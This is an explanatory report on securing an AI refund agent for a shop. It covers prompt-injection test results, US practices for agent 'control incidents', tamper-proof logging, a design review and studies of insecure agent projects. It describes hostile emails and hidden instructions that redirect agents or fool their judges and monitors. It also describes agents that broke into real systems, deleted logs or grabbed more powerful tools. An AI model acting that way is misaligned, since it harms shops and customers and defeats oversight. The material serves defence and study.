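Researchers wrote 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. Attacks hidden in search results weakened as the assistant worked, with the average score falling from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. Harmful requests from the user didn't weaken, going from 0.42 to 0.44. The difference is probably because each rewrite drops material unrelated to the user's topic, and a harmful request from the user sets that topic.

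At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. The testers then instructed the final stage not to include unrelated links or text. This roughly halved the average score for the attacks it targeted, but the best attack in each scenario still scored the maximum of 1. An adaptive attacker would use the best attack, so the average makes this defence look better than it is.

In a separate experiment with 2,200 harmful requests, screening content with a small model and putting safety rules in the prompts reduced the success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%, which means about 80 requests still succeeded. A model judge scored these results. A different model judge scored most of the scenarios in the first experiment, and on a sample of 99 reports from that experiment, it gave exactly the same score as a person 76.8% of the time.

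The study has other limits. The assistant's tools could only search, so the testers couldn't measure misuse of tools that make changes. They tested attacks but not ordinary mistakes, and didn't measure whether the new instructions made the assistant less useful. They also inserted the hostile text directly, so the scores don't show how often a real attacker could get a hostile document to the assistant.

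The shop could use the same method at two points. It could give hostile emails directly to the quarantined model and count how often they change the reason it chooses. It could send hostile refund requests directly to the payment check, which should reject every one that breaks a rule. The shop could then do complete runs with a test payment service to see whether the parts work together. It wouldn't need a judge to score refunds, because the test service's records show exactly what it paid.

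### The US practices for control incidents

In the summer of 2026, models from at least three firms broke into real systems, as Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but can also apply to companies that deploy agents.

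National Law Review explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the operator's means of oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes anything caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model. For example, it could be a control incident if the refund agent copied customer records to an outside website to keep track of its cases, but not if a customer's email had told it to copy them.

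The practices cover five stages.

| Stage | Main recommendations | What the shop might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access, build ways to stop agents quickly, hold drills, and start only if senior leaders accept the risk | Practise switching off the agent and handling a day's email by hand |
| Detect | Define each agent's boundary, and monitor the model, harness, host computer and network | Add a fake order that no real case should open |
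| Respond | Preserve evidence, stop affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials | Hold the refunds due to go out the next morning |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified versions, fix the weakness and test the controls before restarting | Repeat the incident with a test payment service |
| Report | Notify affected parties, meet legal duties and share lessons | Tell the buyer whose address leaked |

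A fake order can serve as a canary, something with no legitimate use that triggers an alert when an agent touches it. The agencies also recommend attacking the monitors in tests, because an agent's output might contain text that manipulates the monitor reading it. The Vanguard USA adds that organisations should have a policy for shutting agents down if monitoring fails. Organisations should use AI systems as testers only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

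Isolating one computer may not stop an incident because an agent can reach many connected services, according to NIST workshop participants cited in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Besides stopping the agent's process, staff have to revoke its credentials and cancel anything it has queued. Deleting a single-use sandbox after a job can destroy the evidence, so the harness should copy the logs elsewhere as the job runs, and staff need a way to stop the deletion.

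The agencies recommend checking that the new controls would have caught the incident before restarting the agent. An agent may behave differently the second time, so one clean run proves little. The shop can test more reliably by sending the recorded tool calls to the repaired payment check, which always gives the same result for the same call.

### Criticism from deployers

The chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect the organisations agents harm. Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and by the article's count, agents reached an outside party in about half of them. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The practices tell AI companies to notify them, but notice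 can come late. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence may be gone by the time they learn of a breach.

Mitiga also objects that the recommended monitoring layers leave out identity records, which show the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent used. This gap matters to deployers because a shop that uses another company's agent may be unable to see the model's output but can see which account opened an order. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point doesn't depend on its products.

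Excluding attacks from the definition also causes a practical problem. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article, sponsored by the identity-security firm BeyondTrust, which notes that responders often don't know at first why an agent acted. They do have its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions, so the article advises asking whose credential it used. The first steps should be the same whether or not there was an attack, though the distinction is useful later, when the shop has to decide whether to change the model's task or block an attacker.

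NIST may fill some of these gaps. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans guidance on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and is considering a second part on misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadlines. Meanwhile, deployers can start preparing. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends that they list every identity the agent uses, map its data flows, describe how it can fail, and decide in advance which parts they can isolate without stopping the business.

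### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own logs can damage the evidence of what it did. It might delete them while clearing disk space, or a prompt injection might cause it to remove the entries that would reveal the attack. The harness should send the logs to a separate system, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The agent should have no credential for that system.

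Logs can also be tamper-evident, meaning that changes leave a trace. Each entry includes a hash, a short value calculated from the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash, so the logging system should regularly copy the latest hash to a separately controlled system.

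For each action, the shop should record the time, the case, the exact tool call, the credential and the versions of the model and rules. It should record refused actions too, since they may be the only sign of a near-miss. Logging full emails helps investigators but also exposes customers' data, a conflict that participants at NIST's workshop raised. The shop could store the emails separately from the rest of the log, restrict who can read them and delete them sooner. According to the Technology Policy Institute, several organisations told NIST that standards for agent logs are underdeveloped.

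The agent's own account can't replace these records. When asked why it did something, a model generates new text from whatever is in its context. It has no separate record of what caused the action. The harness may have condensed the relevant part of the session, or the context may still contain an attacker's text. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that merely rationalise an outcome from those that provide testable evidence.

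The most useful evidence often comes from the system the agent acted on. If the agent reports that it paid one $40 refund and the payment service recorded two, staff should rely on the payment service's record. They can still use the agent's explanation as a lead. If it says an email authorised the second payment, they can look for that email.

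## Reviewing a complete design for common mistakes

A system can have a sound payment check, sandbox and log and still have gaps between them. A reviewer can find these gaps by checking the whole design against a single set of mishaps. Applying the same set to the refund agent's first version and its revision also shows how much the safeguards save and what they cost.

### The first version

In the first version, one language model does everything. It looks up orders through the shop website's database account, which can also change prices and delete customer records. It can pay refunds of any amount to any account, and it can start copies of itself, with the same tools, to examine photographs. The refund policy is in the prompt. A filter checks each reply for card numbers and offensive language.

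Faraz, in *The Refund Bot That Approved $127,000 in One Afternoon*, describes building a similar agent for an online retailer. Its prompt contained the refund limits and an instruction to always prioritise customer satisfaction. The agent passed all 20 test cases, then approved $127,340 in refunds in its first five hours, including $2,400 for headphones that a customer found uncomfortable. Nobody has verified this account, but 20 clean runs are consistent with an error rate of up to 14%, so the test couldn't have ruled out such a failure. Faraz reports that the bad approvals ended after he replaced the model's discretion with fixed thresholds.

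### The revised version

The revised version handles an email in six steps.

1. Code finds the order number, checks that the sender's address matches the buyer's, and fixes the order for the case. If the addresses don't match, the case goes to an employee.
2. The harness gets a credential that can read four fields of that order and expires when the case closes.
3. A model without tools reads the email and chooses one of four reasons. A separate call, also without tools, labels any photograph "cracked", "intact" or "unclear". Scripts that open attachments run in a small virtual machine with no network.
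4. Code proposes a refund, taking the amount from the order record. The payment check, which alone has the payment key, applies the shop's three rules.
5. Refunds of up to $50 wait until 10 the next morning and then go to the original card. Larger refunds and all refusals go to an employee.
6. Code answers common questions with fixed messages to the buyer on file. A model drafts any other reply, and an employee approves it.

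The harness sends a record of each step to a log that no model can change.

The address check in step 1 comes from the review. *trajectory-judge* (2026) sets out eight rules for a retailer's refund agent, and the first is to verify the customer's identity before acting on an order. The shop's payment rules didn't include this check, so a mistyped order number could have sent a refund to a stranger's card.

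The design also lacks two limits. The $1,000 daily limit covers only refunds that the agent pays by itself, so an employee could approve any number of convincing false claims above $50. The shop limits approved refunds to $3,000 a day unless the owner agrees to more. The $2 limit on model spending applies to each case, but anyone can open thousands of cases by sending emails, so the shop also limits total model spending to $100 a day.

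### Five events

| Event | First version | Boundary in the revised version | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email asks for money to go to an outside account | The agent pays, and the filter sees only the reply | The refund tool has no account field, and the amount comes from the order | A false damage claim can win up to $50 without review |
| The agent misreads order 4417 as 4471 | It refunds a stranger and may reveal her address | Code reads the number and compares the sender with the buyer | A customer with both orders may get the wrong refund |
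| An attacker obtains the database credential | The attacker can copy or delete every customer record | The credential covers four fields of one order and soon expires | Details of one purchase leak |
| A photograph sub-agent loops | It runs until someone notices, and may repeat refunds | The harness makes one call, with a time limit and no tools | Up to $2 in model charges |
| The order database fails, so the 30-day check can't run | The model decides without the delivery date | The payment check refuses to pay | Honest customers wait |

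Real products have been vulnerable to attacks like the hostile email. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce that let attackers extract company data through public forms. Both companies issued patches. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a less obvious attack, in which a customer's comment on a support ticket claims that staff have already agreed to a full refund. The revised version's list of reasons has no place for that claim, but the claim could still get into a draft reply, where the employee would have to notice it.

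The broad login makes the failed check more dangerous. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 models and found that many switched to more powerful tools after repeated failures, even when a less powerful one would have been enough. An agent with the website's account could respond to a missing delivery date by writing one into the order.

In the revised version, the payment key is the one credential whose theft would defeat most of these limits, because a thief could contact the payment service directly and bypass the shop's rules. The shop should therefore ask the payment service to restrict the key to refunds on past orders and to enforce its own daily limit.

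A reviewer can run most of these events without a model. Fokou did this in *PARALLAX* (2026), testing an open-source agent system with 280 attacks. The system's default settings blocked 98.9% of the attacks and no legitimate actions, while its strictest settings blocked all the attacks.

### The worst daily loss

The calculation uses these assumptions:

- The shop's payment account holds $50,000, and the payment service will pay out all of it.
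- The model supplier cuts the shop off after $1,000 of charges in a day. One loop that makes a five-cent call every five seconds would cost $864.
- In the revised version, the limits work and nobody steals the payment key.

| Loss in one day | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds without an employee's approval | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Refunds an employee wrongly approves | $0 | $3,000 |
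| Model charges | $1,000 | $100 |
| Total | $51,000 | $4,100 |

Most of the remaining risk comes from the employee's decisions. The total would reach $4,100 only if every refund that day were wrong, since legitimate refunds count towards the same limits. The totals leave out the cost of leaked customer records and altered prices. Including those costs would mainly raise the first version's total.

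### What the revision costs

The earlier example of reviewer load assumed that all 250 daily emails led to refunds. Suppose instead that a normal day looks like this:

| Emails | How the shop handles them | Staff time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 150 common questions | Fixed message | None |
| 20 small refunds, averaging $30 | Automatic, the next morning | None |
| 15 refunds above $50 | Employee decides | 30 minutes |
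| 15 claims that code can't settle | Employee decides | 30 minutes |
| 50 other questions | Employee approves a draft | 100 minutes |

The employee spends two hours and 40 minutes a day on reviews, whereas checking every email would take more than eight hours. At $30 an hour, the reviews cost $80 a day. The revision lowers the worst daily loss by $46,900, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one such day every 19 months.

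Almost all the delay comes from waiting for people and for the morning payment run. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that its own authorisation checks took microseconds and concluded that the main burden was operating the system. In an example from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with a $500 limit escalated an $899 refund request and told the customer to expect the refund within one business day. The shop's larger refunds would probably take about as long.

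The revision also turns away some legitimate requests. Suppose ten of the 15 claims that code can't settle are valid. Some customers wrote from a different email address, some have closed their card, and some have a product that failed after 30 days but are still legally entitled to a refund. The system then wrongly holds 4% of the day's emails. If the employee also gets one of the ten wrong, one honest customer a day doesn't get a refund the shop owes.

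Other systems have similar drawbacks. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted $989.70 back on a Mastercard but had paid with a gift card, so the policy check blocked the refund. *AID-Guard* (2026) found that its strictest authorisation setting made the agent less useful on harmless tasks. The shop should therefore count wrongly held requests every week and adjust its rules.

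### A table of common mistakes

| Mistake | Visible sign | Quick test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule only in the prompt | No code contains the limit | Send a forbidden tool call to the harness | Enforce the rule outside the model |
| Tools reviewed one at a time | Nobody owns the data-flow map | Trace a stranger's text to every outward channel | Break each dangerous path |
| Agent uses a person's login | Logs show an employee's name | Search the agent's environment for credentials | Give the agent its own identity |
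| Shared credential | Two agents have the same name in the logs | Revoke one agent's access and see if the other stops | Issue one credential per agent |
| General-purpose tool | The tool accepts any query or command | Request an unrelated record | Build a narrow tool |
| Permanent access for a temporary task | The credential has no expiry date | Use it after the task ends | Set an expiry date |
| Proxy approves any request | The proxy checks only the destination | Request a forbidden operation at an approved address | Check the operation too |
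| Filter as the only barrier | Safety depends on recognising attacks | Switch the filter off and repeat an attack | Limit what untrusted text can affect |
| Judge reads the attacker's text | The judge's input includes emails or web pages | Plant an instruction addressed to the judge | Show it trusted records and the proposed action |
| Check only on the final answer | The check runs after the tools | Compare the times of the payment and the check | Check before each consequential action |
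| Check that fails open | Errors let actions continue | Switch off a service the check needs | Refuse on any error |
| Limit on single actions only | The code keeps no running total | Split a forbidden payment in two | Add limits per order and per day |
| Half a sandbox | The settings cover files or network, but not both | Try to read an outside file and contact an outside address | Restrict both |
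| Layers that share a weakness | One component enforces several limits | List what fails if an attacker controls it | Add an independent layer |
| Approval for everything | Staff approve nearly all requests in seconds | Mix in known bad requests | Ask about fewer actions |
| Broad standing permission | An "always allow" rule names a whole program | List everything else the rule permits | Narrow it and add an expiry date |
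| Agent writes its own approval request | The reviewer sees only a summary | Make the summary contradict the tool call | Build the request from records |
| Backup within the agent's reach | The same account controls data and backup | Try to delete a test backup as the agent | Use a separate account and practise restoring |
| Memory saves untrusted text | Notes have no source | Plant a false rule and open another case | Save fixed fields, or label each note |
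| Rule lost from a long session | The rule appears only in old messages | Condense the context and repeat a forbidden request | Enforce it in code or add it back each time |
| Sub-agent inherits full access | It uses its parent's credential | Ask it to use a tool it doesn't need | Grant a subset for one task |
| Trust in other agents' messages | Agents exchange free text | Hide an instruction in a sub-agent's input | Use fixed fields and treat them as untrusted |
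| All-powerful coordinator | One agent sees all data and controls every agent | Plant an error there and see how far it spreads | Split its role |
| Loop without a limit | Only the model can end it | Substitute a program that never finishes | Cap steps, depth and spending |
| Unreviewed tools | The agent installs tools or loads the latest version | Change a test tool's description and see if it loads | Approve and pin each version |
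| Success rate reported alone | The test report has one score | Ask for the attack and wrongful-block rates | Report all four measures |
| Logs the agent can change | The agent's account can delete entries | Try to delete a test entry | Send logs to a separate system |

### How common these mistakes are

Researchers have measured only some of these mistakes, mostly in public code. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the code, settings, documentation and tests of 157 popular open-source agent projects. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands, 45 had no visible sandbox. Of the 155 that handled credentials, 56 had no visible measures to keep them secret. Of all 157 projects, 137 had ordinary software tests, but only eight tested for prompt injection or similar attacks. The study recorded whether a safeguard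 existed in the code, not whether it worked, and some projects may have safeguards elsewhere.

Estimates of how many systems lack loop limits vary widely. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated analysis on 6,549 Python agent projects and checked its 74 warnings by hand. They confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects (0.7%). *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) found that 76 of 200 systems (38%) lacked explicit limits on retries, waiting time or response size. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. The second study counts a call with no time limit even if it isn't in a loop. Hou and colleagues excluded loops that a framework's default settings would stop.

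Three studies of MCP servers give very different figures for missing authentication:

- Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for risky patterns. The scan flagged 9.6% for unauthenticated network exposure, which fell to 6.8% after a correction for false alarms.
- Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, contacted 7,973 live servers and found that 40.6% required no authentication.
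- Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth.

The registry includes many servers that run only on a user's own computer, so its lower figure isn't surprising. Padilla's 91.8% counts all servers without OAuth, including any that require a fixed key, so the share open to anyone may be lower. Counted the same way, the figure for Zhou and colleagues' sample would be about 70%. Most of the open servers they inspected were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer-management records, including names and addresses.

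Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers. About 41% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved their remote address to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but users would get no warning of a malicious one. A server's GitHub stars had almost no correlation with the number of problems in its code, so a shop shouldn't rely on popularity instead of review.

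Agent skills also commonly have more access than they need. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,312 skills and tested suspicious ones on sample tasks. It found 6,590 skills, 9.6% of the total, that did something the task didn't authorise or need. One skill for tracking work sessions also included an instruction to send its report to an outside Telegram account.

Vulnerability databases, like incident archives, can't show how common mistakes are. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 MCP vulnerabilities among 119 public records, and *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 across 45 servers.

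Some published lists of anti-patterns rest only on their authors' experience. *Anti-Patterns and Composition Examples* names 15 but describes no sample or method, and it gives no source for the "88% production failure rate" it attributes to one of them. Machine Learning Mastery's *Building AI Agents?* lists nine, also without measurements. Such lists can suggest what to look for, but their advice sometimes conflicts. IBM's *Foundational architecture* recommends splitting an agent with hundreds of instructions into several sub-agents, while Machine Learning Mastery advises narrowing the agent's job first and adding agents only when measurements justify it. The shop's revised version follows Machine Learning Mastery's advice, mainly because each added sub-agent could loop or pass on a false claim.
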